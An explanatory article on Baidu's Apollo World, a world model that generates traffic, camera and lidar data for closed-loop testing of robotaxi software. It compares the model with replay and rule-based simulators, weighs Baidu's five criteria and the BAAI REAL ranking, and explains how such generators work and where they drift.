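# Apollo World: Baidu's world model for training and testing driverless cars

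## What Baidu announced and how driving simulators worked before

Apollo World is a simulator for driverless cars, built by the Chinese internet company Baidu. It is a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change given its past and the actions taken in it. Apollo World generates virtual traffic and the camera images and lidar readings that a car in that traffic would receive. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. AI Driver, the software that drives Baidu's robotaxis, can then drive through a virtual city where mistakes injure nobody and engineers can repeat a situation as often as they like.

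Baidu's Apollo unit, which develops the company's driverless cars, presented Apollo World on 3 November 2026 at Baidu's AI Day in Shenzhen. The speakers were Wang Liang, chief architect of Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group and chairman of its technical committee, and Yang Ze, who leads the group's world-model team. On 28 October, the Chinese financial outlet STAR Market Daily had reported that Baidu was developing a world model and would soon share its progress. At that point, Baidu had not disclosed what the model was for or how it related to Apollo Go, its robotaxi service (Luobo Kuaipao in Chinese), according to TechNode's *Baidu reportedly developing world model as autonomous-driving ambitions expand* (2026).

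At the launch in Shenzhen, Baidu said that Apollo Go, which operates in 28 cities, already uses the model for testing and validation as it expands abroad (Sia, 2026, *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*). The launch slogan was "let AI train AI", which Gasgoo used in its headline, *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026). *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Wang told the audience a world model for driving should be an "examiner" of safety and not a "painter" of videos.

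Baidu calls Apollo World an "agent-driven, full-modal" world model for "physical AI". "Agent-driven" refers to the traffic. Yang said that the model treats every road user in the virtual scene as an AI agent that can decide and interact (quoted in 可杨, 2026, *百度首次披露Apollo World具身世界模型*). "Full-modal", which some English reports translate as "multimodal", means that the model produces data for several types of sensor, including cameras and lidar. "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that controls machines in the physical world, and Baidu suggested that the same technology could later be used for robots.

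Reports of the launch disagree about what Baidu does with Apollo World today. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports Baidu as saying that it already uses the model to train its robotaxi fleet. Sia, Lucia and 可杨 all give the present use as testing and validation. A Securities Times article on a Chinese finance portal, 东方财富网's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026), also gives testing and validation as the current use, but it describes a virtual training environment in which AI Driver is the "student" as well. The difference matters because testing evaluates the driving software without changing it, whereas training changes it, so a fault in the simulated world can affect how the real car drives. Most of the accounts agree on testing, and the slogan claims somewhat more than that.

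### Level 4, end-to-end driving and the closed loop

Apollo Go's cars operate at Level 4 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that works everywhere). At Level 4, the car drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, without a human ready to take over. A person behind the wheel can correct the errors of lower-level driver-assistance software, but a fully driverless Level 4 car has no such person, so the developer has to find the errors before passengers get in.

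How hard they are to find depends on how the driving software is built. For most of the past decade, developers divided the software into separate modules. A perception module turned sensor data into a list of objects (a cyclist, 20 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second), a prediction module estimated where each object would go, and a planning module chose the car's path. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports Wang's objections that errors compound from one module to the next and that the modules rely on hand-written rules. An end-to-end driving model replaces the modules with a single trained network that turns sensor data into driving actions. Baidu says its end-to-end software has covered more than a million kilometres in fully driverless operation, 东方财富网 reported.

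Wang acknowledged that end-to-end models are less predictable, and Lucia reported his view that virtual testing helps to catch problems before developers deploy them on a large scale. When a layered system brakes for no reason, engineers can check its list of objects for a phantom pedestrian. A single network may offer no such list, so they have to learn its behaviour largely by trying it out.

Testing an end-to-end model also requires more from a simulator. To test the planning module of a layered system, a simulator can supply the object list directly, without simulating the sensors. An end-to-end model takes in camera images and lidar points, so the simulator must generate both at every moment from the virtual car's current position.

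That requirement leads to closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change the simulated world and the changed world becomes the car's next input. *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (Synced), describes one turn of the loop. AI Driver reads simulated camera and lidar data and outputs acceleration, braking and steering commands. Apollo World uses those commands to update the road and the movements of nearby cars and pedestrians. It then generates new pictures and a new point cloud, which AI Driver reads to begin the next turn. In an open-loop test, by contrast, the software receives recorded data and its commands don't affect that data. Engineers only compare the commands with what the car did during the recording.

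A little notation makes the comparison with older simulators exact. Let x(t) stand for everything on the road at step t apart from the tested car, and a(t) for the tested car's action at that step. A world model learns from data a probability distribution for the next state,

p( x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t), a(1), …, a(t) ),

that is, how likely each possible next state is, given all that has happened and all that the car has done. The car's actions stand to the right of the bar, which is what closes the loop. Many products that go by the name "world model" do less than this. Gasgoo notes that companies also use the term for video generators and for 3D scenes that a user can wander through, and Baidu brought its own five criteria for a world model to the launch partly in response.

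### Replay simulation

Engineers have tested driving software in simulators for well over a decade, and the basic method is replay. A car with sensors records a real drive, and engineers play the recording to each new version of the software. Replay is useful because the recording shows how real road users behaved and stays the same in every run, so engineers can compare two versions of the software in the same situation. If a new version fails to detect a pedestrian that the old one detected, replay will reveal the failure.

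A replay becomes unrealistic when the tested car does something the recording car did not do. Wang described a replay as the complete recording of a single real drive, in which pedestrians and vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. Gasgoo gives the example of software that, after an update, changes lanes one second earlier than before. On a real road, nearby drivers would adjust, but in the replay they keep to their old paths, so the scene no longer makes sense and the test is invalid.

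At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in one second. Suppose the recording shows a car approaching from behind in the next lane, whose driver braked when the robotaxi began to move over. The replayed car brakes at the recorded moment, which is now a second late, and may hit the back of the robotaxi. The engineers then see a collision that an attentive driver would have avoided. The error can also make the software look better than it is. If the recorded driver slowed down to let the robotaxi in, the replayed car will slow down at the same moment, even for a version of the software that cuts in so aggressively that no real driver would have made room. Engineers therefore can't correct the results just by discounting the crashes, because some of the passes are wrong too.

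In the notation above, replay sets x(t+1) to its recorded value whatever a(t) is, so the tested car's actions have no effect on it. The sensor data have a similar problem. The recorded pictures show the road from the recording car's position, so a tested car that has moved one lane over needs pictures that no camera took. Software can fill in a small shift of viewpoint, but the difference between the recording and the test grows as the drive goes on. If the tested car leaves one junction a second earlier than the recording car did, it can get a green light instead of a red one at the next, and from then on the recording has little to do with its situation.

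Replay is therefore most reliable when the new software drives almost exactly as the old software did, which is also when engineers learn least from it. This limitation matters a great deal for testing decisions but hardly at all for testing perception, such as whether the software detected a cyclist. With an end-to-end model, engineers can't cleanly test the two separately.

### Scripted and rule-driven traffic

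Engineers can also script traffic instead of recording it. They can make a virtual car cut in from the next lane, send a pedestrian across the road, or have a traffic light malfunction. This lets them test dangerous situations whenever they want, which they can't do with replayed recordings or on the open road. DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a column that admires Apollo World, compares the older simulators to an exam for which the candidate has the script in advance. Virtual cars that follow preset paths also have the same flaw as recorded ones, because they don't react when the tested car changes its strategy.

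The usual fix is to give the virtual cars rules instead of paths. A simple rule is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 30 metres at 54 km/h (15 metres per second). If the tested car moves in only 15 metres ahead, the virtual car behind it brakes until the gap is 30 metres again. This is closed-loop simulation, since x(t+1) now depends on a(t), and it solves the crude form of the lane-change problem.

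The simulated traffic still lacks variety. Under the two-second rule, every virtual driver brakes for every merging car. Real drivers may brake, speed up to close the gap, swerve into another lane, or fail to notice because they are looking at a phone. Engineers can write a rule for each behaviour they think of, but they must also decide how often each rule applies and how the rules combine at a junction with a dozen people in it. According to 机器之心, preset rules can't easily cover the complex, changing interactions on open roads. Driving software that performs well among rule-following cars may have come to rely on them giving way, which human drivers don't always do.

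This case against rules is plausible, though neither 机器之心 nor DoNews backs it with a measurement, and both accounts are sympathetic to Baidu. A learned world model is richer than a rule-based simulator, but its limits are less well known and it is harder to audit. When a rule-driven car does something odd, an engineer can read the rule to find out why. A learned model can contain behaviour that nobody thought to write down, including behaviour that no human driver would produce, and nobody can check the model by reading it.

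### The "impossible triangle"

Real roads have none of these defects, and Baidu still tests on them. Its argument for doing so less rests on what Wang called an "impossible triangle" of three goals that conflict with one another. He conceded at the start of his speech that driverless driving has not yet reached large scale. Gasgoo lists the three goals as absolute safety, a human-like driving experience, and coverage of every kind of scenario across different cities. 机器之心 and DoNews shorten them to safety, intelligence and scale. According to DoNews, safety requires the developer to verify enough risky scenarios, intelligence requires the car to handle changing interactions in open traffic, and scale requires the developer to extend both to new cities faster and at lower cost.

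These goals conflict. A car that stops whenever it is in doubt will rarely hit anything, but it will block junctions and annoy its passengers. If it merges as confidently as a local taxi driver, more can go wrong, so it needs more testing, and much of that testing must be repeated in each new city. Yang said each version of the software went through more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. At that scale, it becomes very expensive for a company to both expand quickly and test thoroughly.

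More driving also brings diminishing returns. 机器之心 points out that a car may cover several hundred thousand kilometres of ordinary traffic without encountering the interaction that engineers want to study. If an event happens on average once in a million kilometres, independently of what came before, a fleet that drives a million kilometres still has a 37 per cent chance (1/e) of never encountering it. Wang's examples, which no developer can schedule on a public street, included a child who darts across the road and an arguing couple who suddenly lie down in the car's blind spot.

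Still, "impossible" is an overstatement. The argument shows that road testing alone is a slow and expensive way to reach the three goals together, but not that the goals conflict in principle. Baidu was carrying passengers in driverless cars well before it announced Apollo World. Wang blamed much of the difficulty on the layered design of older driving software, but replacing that design with an end-to-end model does not reduce the need for testing and, by his own account, makes the software less predictable. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a car that does well in the simulator's virtual city will do as well in a real one.

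### What Baidu has not disclosed

Baidu has described Apollo World in outline. The model takes steering, throttle and brake commands and generates camera and lidar data. 机器之心 calls the generator "causal autoregressive", meaning it produces the scene one step at a time, with each step depending on the ones before it. Lucia reported that Baidu trained the model on more than a billion "high-value" frames.

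The nearest thing to a company release is Sia's article, which credits its account to Baidu. Neither it nor the launch reports by Reuters, Lucia and 东方财富网 cite a technical paper, and all four lack the following:

- the architecture of the network and its number of parameters
- the training method, including where the billion frames came from and what made them "high-value"
- the resolution and frame rate of the generated sensor data, and the hardware needed to produce them
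- the method by which Baidu gave the simulated road users their behaviour
- the method by which AI Driver learns inside Apollo World, if Baidu already trains it there
- scores on any public benchmark
- a measured comparison between AI Driver's results in Apollo World and its results on real roads

Without these, outside researchers can compare Baidu's description with published systems that use similar techniques, but they cannot reproduce its tests or check its figures.

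## Baidu's five criteria for a world model

Baidu has published no benchmark scores for Apollo World, but at the launch it published a standard for judging world models, which it calls "2+3". A system must meet the first two criteria, causality and interactivity, to count as a world model. The other three, physical accuracy, persistence and real-time speed, measure how good a world model is. Sia and 东方财富网 give nearly the same wording for all five.

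### The two requirements in one formula

Causality, in Baidu's sense, means that the model works in the direction of time. It predicts the next moment from the present and the past, and does not piece pictures together to reconstruct what came before. Interactivity means that an action from outside changes what happens next. The formula given earlier for a world model contains both:

p( x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t), a(1), …, a(t) )

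Here x(t) is again the road around the tested car, and a(t) is the car's action. Causality means that no term to the right of the bar has a step number above t. Interactivity means that the probabilities depend on the actions, so in at least some situations braking and accelerating give different distributions for x(t+1).

Many video generators lack causality because they produce all the frames of a clip together, and frame 10 can depend on frame 40. Such a generator learns one joint distribution for the whole clip. The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution into step-by-step predictions,

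p( x(1), …, x(T) ) = p( x(1) ) · p( x(2) | x(1) ) · … · p( x(T) | x(1), …, x(T−1) ),

so in principle the clip generator implies a causal prediction. In practice it never computes the separate steps, and a driving test needs them. AI Driver chooses a(10) after it has received frame 10, but by then the generator has already fixed frame 11 and everything after it. To take the car's actions into account, the generator would need the whole list of actions before AI Driver had received a single picture. The closed loop therefore can't run.

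Without interactivity the loop does run, but the car's actions have no effect, as in replay simulation.

A model can meet both requirements, using only the past and responding to the car's actions, and still get cause and effect wrong. In recorded drives, people mostly brake because there is something to brake for. A model trained on those recordings may learn that braking goes with an obstacle, and so generate a pedestrian in front of the car when AI Driver brakes on an empty road.

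Engineers can test causality by changing the later inputs and checking that the earlier output stays the same. Baidu's only evidence on this point is its description of the model as "causal autoregressive". To test interactivity, engineers can start the simulator twice from the same moment with the same random numbers, give the car a different command each time, and measure how far the two simulations diverge. They then need to know whether the real world would have diverged in the same way. *WorldOracle* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, compares predictions with what happened when a real robot carried out the same actions. None of the earlier benchmarks it reviews does this directly. The comparison is harder for traffic, because nobody can run the same junction twice with the same drivers. A developer could still compare how often real and simulated drivers give way to a car that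 merges 15 metres ahead of them. Baidu has described simulated road users reacting when the car slows or changes lane, but it has published no such comparison.

### The three measures of quality

Baidu defines physical accuracy by whether the simulated states follow the laws of the physical world and whether abilities learned in the simulator still work outside it. Researchers have several tests for the first. Physics-IQ, which the research institute INSAIT developed with Google DeepMind, uses 396 real videos of events from fluid dynamics to solid mechanics to test whether a model can predict motion, according to INSAIT's *New Benchmark “Physics-IQ” Challenges AI Video Models’ Understanding of the Physical World*. *PAI-Bench*, with 2,808 real-world cases, found that video generators often look realistic but struggle with physical consistency. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2026) concluded in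 *WorldLens* that generated driving scenes "look convincing but often fail physically or behaviorally". Baidu has not published results on any of these tests. Only a comparison with real roads can settle whether abilities carry over, and Baidu has not published one.

Persistence is how long objects and details in the simulated world stay stable. A simple test would be to drive around the block and count how many of the parked cars, signs and shopfronts are still there and unchanged. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (Robbyant Team, 2026) reports that LingBot-World, an open-source world simulator, keeps its context consistent over a "minute-level horizon". That is probably too short for a taxi ride across a city. Baidu says that Apollo World can simulate whole trips, but it has not said how long a run lasts or how much the simulated world drifts along the way.

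Baidu's real-time speed criterion requires low latency and a computing time that doesn't grow as the simulated world becomes more complex. Engineers could check the second requirement by timing one step with five road users in view and another with fifty. Wang said that a driverless car has to make each safety decision within 1/30 of a second. The Robbyant Team reports that LingBot-World has a latency of under one second at 16 frames per second. With a delay near that limit, the car would be reacting to pictures almost a second old, which would make a simulation useless if its clock kept running. If the simulator stops its clock while it computes the next frame, speed affects the cost of a test more than its validity, except when engineers are testing the car's own computer, whose delays are part of what they are measuring. Baidu's figure of up to 100,000 simulated kilometres a day is little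 evidence of low latency, because many slow simulations running side by side could reach the same total.

### Other systems that share the name

OpenAI called its 2024 technical report on the video generator Sora *Video generation models as world simulators*. As OpenAI described it then, Sora could generate an entire clip at once from a text prompt. Used this way, it fails both of Baidu's requirements. The user writes the prompt before the clip begins but can't steer a car through it.

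Google DeepMind's Genie 3 comes much closer. It generates an environment step by step as the user moves through it, so each new view depends on the past and on what the user has just done. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, built a driving model on Genie 3. According to DoNews, Waymo's model generates camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it through driving actions, the layout of the scene or plain language. Waymo has shown it producing a tornado, a flooded neighbourhood and an elephant on the road. DoNews lists generating camera and lidar data together as one of the abilities given more emphasis in Apollo World than in Waymo's model, although it also says both systems can do this.

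World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes the models Marble and Atlas, which build 3D spaces from text, images, video and 3D data. Users can walk around in these spaces and edit them. As DoNews points out, World Labs concentrates on where things are and how a space fits together, while Baidu concentrates on what other road users do after the car has acted. In a static scene, moving the camera changes the view but not x(t). Such a scene can persist perfectly, because nothing in it has to be generated again, and still fail the interactivity requirement. World Labs has begun to explore using Atlas to train robots in simulation, where a scene would have to respond to the robot.

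| System | Causality | Interactivity | Main strength or weakness on the other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, generating a whole clip | No | No | Realistic pictures, unreliable physics |
| Genie 3 | Yes | Yes | Accuracy for driving needs separate tests |
| Marble and Atlas, as static scenes | Nothing moves, so it hardly applies | View only | Strong persistence |
| Replay simulation | Yes | No | Accurate until the car departs from the recording |
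| Rule-driven traffic | Yes | Yes | Stable and fast, but with little variety |

The last two rows show how much the two requirements matter. A replay is physically accurate, because the events really happened, and it doesn't drift, so it would do very well on the measures of quality. It still fails as a world model because it doesn't respond to the car. Rule-driven traffic meets both requirements, since a virtual driver following the two-second rule responds to the tested car using only the present state. The "2+3" wording doesn't require a model to have learned its behaviour from data. Taken literally, the hand-written simulators that Apollo World is supposed to improve on therefore meet the standard, unless one adds the condition, usual in research, that a world model must be learned.

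### A standard from the maker of the product

Baidu wrote this standard and presented it alongside its own product. *世界模型变天了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, objects that the standard works only if other developers accept it, and that Baidu's own data are the only evidence that Apollo World meets it. The article then cites Apollo Go's figures for cities, rides and kilometres, which show that Baidu has a great deal of real driving to learn from but don't measure any of the five criteria.

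A company can also favour its product through what it leaves out of a standard. The formula gives a probability for each possible next state, but none of the five criteria clearly requires those probabilities to be right. Suppose one in ten real drivers would refuse to let the robotaxi merge, but only one in a thousand simulated drivers would refuse. Even if the simulated traffic obeyed the laws of physics, ran for hours and responded instantly, engineers would badly underestimate the risk of merging. DoNews interprets physical accuracy to include realistic behaviour, but its interpretation doesn't mention how often each behaviour should occur. This is a serious omission because Wang wants the system to be an "examiner" of safety.

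Even so, others in the field had proposed similar criteria. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, more than three months before Baidu's launch, speakers from six Chinese companies discussed how to judge world models. Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026) reports that one of them, Wang Hao, proposed counterfactual prediction (what would have happened after a different action), memory for what stays constant, and speed. These are close to Baidu's interactivity, persistence and real-time speed. Another, Shen Yujun, named accurate actions, physical plausibility and speed. A third, Tao Dacheng, said that a world model should act as an "examiner" during evaluation, the same word that Wang Liang used in Shenzhen. All six companies had their own products to promote, but they were not promoting Apollo World.

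Other definitions are much looser. Li (2025), in *World models new driver for auto autonomy*, describes world models as neural networks that understand and simulate the dynamics of the real world, but does not require them to respond to actions. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2025) define them by the aim of building realistic, dynamic and physically consistent 3D or 4D worlds from images, video or text, which suits a scene builder better than a traffic simulator. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, classes most of the benchmarks it lists as open-loop, so a model can score well on them without responding to actions.

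The two requirements are a useful first filter for a buyer or regulator deciding whether a product can test a driverless car. They exclude Sora's clips and replay for a reason that anyone can check and that doesn't depend on who proposed them. The three measures of quality are a much weaker standard, because Baidu attached no units, test procedures or pass marks to them, so any developer can declare its model persistent.

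### The REAL ranking

On 24 November 2026, three weeks after Baidu's launch, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released a set of tests with scores, called REAL (Real-world Physical AI Evaluation Arena & Leaderboard). BAAI had first surveyed 102 public benchmarks in fields including world models and autonomous driving. According to 网易's *66款模型大横评！物理AI竟有这么多认知盲区？* (2026), it found them fragmented and complained that some of their builders were both "referee and athlete". The complaint applies equally to "2+3", because Baidu set those criteria and also builds a world model.

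REAL covers five areas, which 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026) lists as basic intelligence, adaptive learning, coexistence with humans, safety and reliability, and practical application. BAAI divides these into 55 abilities and 158 indicators. According to 东方财富网's *智源推出REAL平台，构建物理AI真实智能“标尺”* (2026), REAL combines benchmark questions, simulation and trials on real machines, and looks at cost and safety as well as technical performance. The first results are four rankings, none of them for driving. One covers world models, one covers reasoning about physical tasks, and two cover robot manipulation, in simulation and on real robots. BAAI gives the total as 66 models, but the two manipulation rankings cover the same ten, so at most 56 are distinct.

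The world-model ranking covers 16 video generators. BAAI wrote 1,113 test items for it, covering 14 abilities and 31 indicators in three of the five areas. An AI model scored the videos, people reviewed the scores, and BAAI averaged them level by level into a total. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, came first with 53.32, ahead of Seedance 2.5 with 49.28 and Vidu Q4 Preview with 49.05. The best open model, MiniMax H3, came eighth with 38.59. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) gives averages of 48.7 for closed models and 30.3 for open ones. It also reports that BAAI found the models weak in spatial reasoning, physical laws, cause and effect, and working out posture and forces under constraints. They also had trouble generalising to complex scenes, and their safety needed improvement.

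These weaknesses overlap with what Baidu calls physical accuracy, and they support its claim that realistic pictures are a poor guide to that accuracy. But the ranking can't show whether Apollo World does any better, because no report of the ranking gives it a score. The test also evaluates generated videos without having a car interact with the model, so a model could come first without meeting Baidu's interactivity requirement. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, had told 北京商报 in June that many existing tests concentrated on video generation, which did not represent the core ability of a world model. In November he advised against dwelling on what a "true" world model is and said that successful, reliable and cheap deployment mattered more, 智东西 reported.

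BAAI says it acts only as a referee. It is more independent of the products at the top of its ranking than Baidu is of Apollo World, but it also builds world models. It unveiled one called Physis-v0.1 in June, as CGTN (2026) reported, and released a newer version on the same day as REAL.

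## Generating camera and lidar data frame by frame

Baidu's five criteria describe what a world model should achieve, not how to build one, and the company has disclosed little about how it built Apollo World. But researchers have published enough work on similar generators to explain what each part has to do and where such systems usually fail.

### One step of the loop

At each step of the closed loop that 机器之心 describes, Apollo World works out the next traffic state from the car's commands and the current scene, and generates camera images and lidar points to match.

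The commands first have to become movement. The textbook method treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel. If the car has speed v, heading θ, wheelbase L, front-wheel angle δ and acceleration a, then after a short time Δt

v′ = v + a·Δt and θ′ = θ + (v/L)·tan δ·Δt.

A car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase that travels at 36 km/h with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees will turn by about 1.8 degrees in a tenth of a second. A simulator can compute this and pass the new position to the generator. Alternatively, the generator can learn the relation from recorded drives, including effects that this calculation leaves out, such as tyre slip and brake delay. But a learned relation can be slightly wrong in every situation. If the simulated car turned by 1.5 degrees every tenth of a second instead of 1.8, it would be more than two metres from the real car's position after three seconds.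 Baidu has not said which method it uses.

The rest of the step covers the other road users and the sensors. Let x(t) again be everything on the road apart from the tested car, and let y(t) be the camera and lidar data. By the chain rule,

p( x(t+1), y(t+1) | past ) = p( x(t+1) | past ) · p( y(t+1) | x(t+1), past ),

where "past" includes the car's actions. The first factor moves the traffic and the second produces what the sensors would pick up. This equation holds for any generator, but designs differ in whether they ever write x(t+1) down. Some systems keep a list of positions and speeds that engineers can read. In others, the traffic exists only implicitly, inside the network that makes the pictures.

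An explicit list helps when a pedestrian walks behind a parked bus. The pedestrian stays on the list while no camera can see them, and reappears on the other side at the right moment. A generator that works only from pictures has to keep the hidden pedestrian in its internal memory, and may lose them. This matters for the tests Baidu cares most about, because several of the dangers Wang Liang described at the launch begin in a blind spot. 机器之心's mention of a "traffic state" suggests that Apollo World uses an explicit list, but a journalist's description of the loop is weak evidence about the network's architecture.

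### What a billion frames amounts to

The billion training frames that Lucia reported come to about 27,800 hours of driving at 10 frames a second, or about 9,260 hours at 30. Baidu has not given the sampling rate, so it is unclear which figure is right.

The word "frame" is also ambiguous, since it may mean either a single image or the images from all the cameras at one moment. If Baidu counted single images from seven cameras, the totals fall to about 3,970 and 1,320 hours. *GEM* (Hassan, 2025), a world model for scenes filmed from a moving viewpoint, used more than 4,000 hours of data from driving, drones and people wearing cameras. Baidu's data could therefore be anywhere from about a third as long as GEM's to about seven times as long.

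Either way, it is a small part of what the fleet has driven. Apollo Go's cars have covered more than 350 million kilometres, according to Sia. At an assumed average of 30 km/h, even 27,800 hours comes to about 830,000 kilometres, or roughly 0.25 per cent of that distance. If the frames came from the fleet, Baidu kept only the small fraction it considered interesting.

That is sensible, since most driving is repetitive, but it affects the probabilities the model learns. Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of every thousand recorded minutes and in one of every twenty selected minutes. A model trained on the selected minutes will produce cut-ins about fifty times too often unless the engineers correct for it. This may do no harm when the car is practicing, but it would be a serious error when estimating how often the car would crash.

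### Latents, diffusion and tokens

A full-HD camera image contains about 6.2 million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 pixels in three colours). Seven such cameras at 10 frames a second produce about 435 million numbers every second, far too many to predict one by one. Developers therefore first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image into a smaller array called a latent and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. An encoder that shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers at each position leaves about 518,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original. The compression loses small details. A traffic light 100 metres away may cover only a few pixels, and if the encoder blurs its colour, later parts of the system cannot restore it.

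Many video autoencoders also compress time, for example by packing four frames into one latent. This saves a lot of computing but works badly for driving. At 10 frames a second, a block of four frames lasts 0.4 seconds, and a brake command that arrives just after a block starts has no effect until the next one. At 50 km/h, the car would travel more than five metres in that time.

Most video generators produce the latents by diffusion. During training, engineers mix a real latent z with random noise ε in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

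z(s) = (1 − s)·z + s·ε.

They then train a network v to predict the difference between the noise and the latent, by minimising the average of

| v( z(s), s, c ) − (ε − z) |².

Here c stands for the conditions, which in a driving model are the earlier frames and the car's actions. To generate a new frame, the program starts from pure noise (s = 1) and moves towards s = 0 in small steps of size h, each time replacing z(s) with z(s) − h·v( z(s), s, c ). The steps have to be small because pure noise is compatible with many pictures, so the network's best estimate at the start is their blurry average. Each step narrows the range of possible pictures a little.

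*Epona* (2025), a driving model, combines diffusion with step-by-step prediction. A transformer (the type of network behind large language models) processes the past frames, and a diffusion network then generates the next one. The same system can plan a path for the car up to 20 times a second if it skips generating video, the step that uses most of the computing.

The main alternative is to turn the image into tokens. The encoder replaces each small patch with the closest entry from a fixed, learned list, and a transformer then predicts the entries in order, much as a language model predicts words. *DrivingWorld* (2024) used this method. It criticised GAIA-1, an earlier system of the same kind, for low quality and visible flaws, and designed its own tokeniser to keep successive frames coherent. *DrivingGPT* (Chen, 2025) alternated image tokens and action tokens in a single sequence, so that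 one network predicts both what the car will see and what it will do.

Tokens make it easy to add the car's actions, but generating them one at a time is slow. An image of 1,024 × 512 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 has 2,048 tokens, so seven cameras would require 14,336 runs of the network for a single moment. *Scale-Temporal Autoregressive World Modeling in Ray Space* (2026) introduced RayNova, which avoids this by predicting a coarse version of each image and then finer ones. It still generates the frames in time order.

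Baidu's "causal autoregressive" label would fit Epona, DrivingGPT or RayNova equally well. It rules out generating a whole clip at once, and little else.

In any of these designs, the network may learn to ignore the driver's commands. On a recorded right-hand bend the car almost always steers right, so the steering signal adds almost no information in training beyond what the earlier pictures show. When AI Driver later steers straight on, the generated picture may still follow the bend. Starting several runs from one scene with different commands can test for this. According to *端到端之后，AI 智驾进入“造世界”阶段* (2026), an article on TMTPost, the Chinese carmaker XPeng has demonstrated this with its own generator, X-World, which produced a right turn, a left turn, a lane change and straight driving on command. Baidu's demonstration of a car that could either join an elevated road or stay below it is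 a similar test, but companies choose which demonstrations to show.

### Making the sensors agree

A robotaxi has several cameras with overlapping views. A cyclist passing from the front camera's view into the side camera's must have the same jacket, speed and position on the road in both. If a generator made each picture separately, the jacket might change colour at the edge of the image, or the cyclist might appear twice.

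X-World generates video for seven cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. Its network uses attention, which lets each patch draw on information from other patches, across cameras and over time. The side camera's picture of the cyclist can then depend on what the front camera showed half a second earlier.

Attention works better if the network knows which patches show the same place. One solution is to build a 3D model of the scene and derive every picture from it. Applied Intuition's article *RAYNOVA* says this often depends on particular overlaps between cameras and on extra training data such as depth measurements. RayNova instead gives each patch a position based on its line of sight. If o is the camera's position and d is the direction of a pixel's line of sight, the six numbers (d, o × d), called Plücker coordinates, describe that line in space. Pixels in different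 cameras get nearly the same numbers if their lines of sight nearly coincide. Applied Intuition says this lets the model handle camera layouts that weren't in its training data, which would be useful to any fleet with more than one type of car.

Lidar makes it harder to keep the generated data consistent, because it measures distance directly. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance D is f·H/D pixels high in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away is 85 pixels high. If the generated lidar points put that pedestrian at 25 metres, the height should be 68 pixels, so the image and the lidar data contradict each other. A driving model that reacts badly to this mismatch has failed on an input that working sensors on a real car would almost never produce.

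*Genesis* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates camera video and lidar together, using a video diffusion model for the cameras and a separate lidar generator that works from a bird's-eye view of the scene. Both receive the same description of the scene, which stops one sensor's output from showing a car that the other's lacks. It can't guarantee that every lidar point lands on the right pixel.

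Baidu says the data for its different sensors likewise show the same future, and DoNews describes the camera and lidar data as synchronised. Wang told a TechNode reporter that the model fuses the two, and his colleague Yang Ze said the combination contains more information than vision alone, as Lucia reported. Neither statement specifies how closely the two outputs match. Engineers could measure this without real-world data by projecting the generated lidar points into the generated images and counting how many fall on the right object, but Baidu has published no such count.

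### Drift

Every generated frame contains small errors, and the next frame builds on them. Drift is the build-up of these errors until objects or details change or vanish. A simplified model shows why the length of a run matters so much. Let e(t) be the error at step t, let each step add a new error d, and let the network enlarge the existing error by a fraction g:

e(t+1) = (1 + g)·e(t) + d.

With g = 0.01, the error after 240 steps (24 seconds at 10 frames a second) is about 990 times d. After 1,200 steps, or two minutes, it is about 15 million times d, and the picture would be unrecognizable. With g = −0.01, the error levels off at 100 times d, however long the run lasts. A long simulation therefore needs a network that shrinks its past errors a little at each step, which helps far more than making each new error smaller.

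Ordinary training, which researchers call teacher forcing, doesn't produce such a network because it teaches the network to predict the next frame from real earlier frames. In use, the network has only the frames it has generated, which contain small errors of kinds that were absent from training, and it hasn't been trained to correct them.

A simple remedy is to corrupt the training data. *RAYNOVA* (Xie, 2026), the supplement to the RayNova paper, describes flipping a random portion of the bits in each token during training, so that the network learns to predict good frames from damaged ones. This improved video quality. In GEM, Hassan addressed the same weakness by varying the amount of diffusion noise according to a frame's position in the sequence.

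But a network's own mistakes, unlike random damage, tend to repeat and err in the same direction. *Self Forcing* (Huang et al., 2025) therefore trains the network on its own output. The network generates a whole clip, making each frame from the frames it has just made, and the training method evaluates the finished clip. *DreamX-World 1.0*, a general-purpose interactive world model, extends this approach to long runs. The RayNova paper also reports a recurrent training method to counter drift over long sequences.

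Published driving models now stay stable for useful but short periods. XPeng has shown 24 seconds of video from all seven cameras, and Epona reached two minutes. A robotaxi trip can last 20 or 30 minutes and pass through dozens of junctions, according to QbitAI's *百度无人车搞出“黑客帝国”！* (2026). Twenty minutes is ten times Epona's length and requires 12,000 frames at 10 frames a second. If Baidu can simulate whole trips, as it claims, it has either improved greatly on these systems or built a design that relies less on the generator's memory.

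The second possibility seems more likely. If a stored map supplies the road layout and an explicit list supplies the traffic, the generator only has to draw them, and an error in one picture can't change where a junction is. This is an inference from how other simulators work, as Baidu hasn't explained its method.

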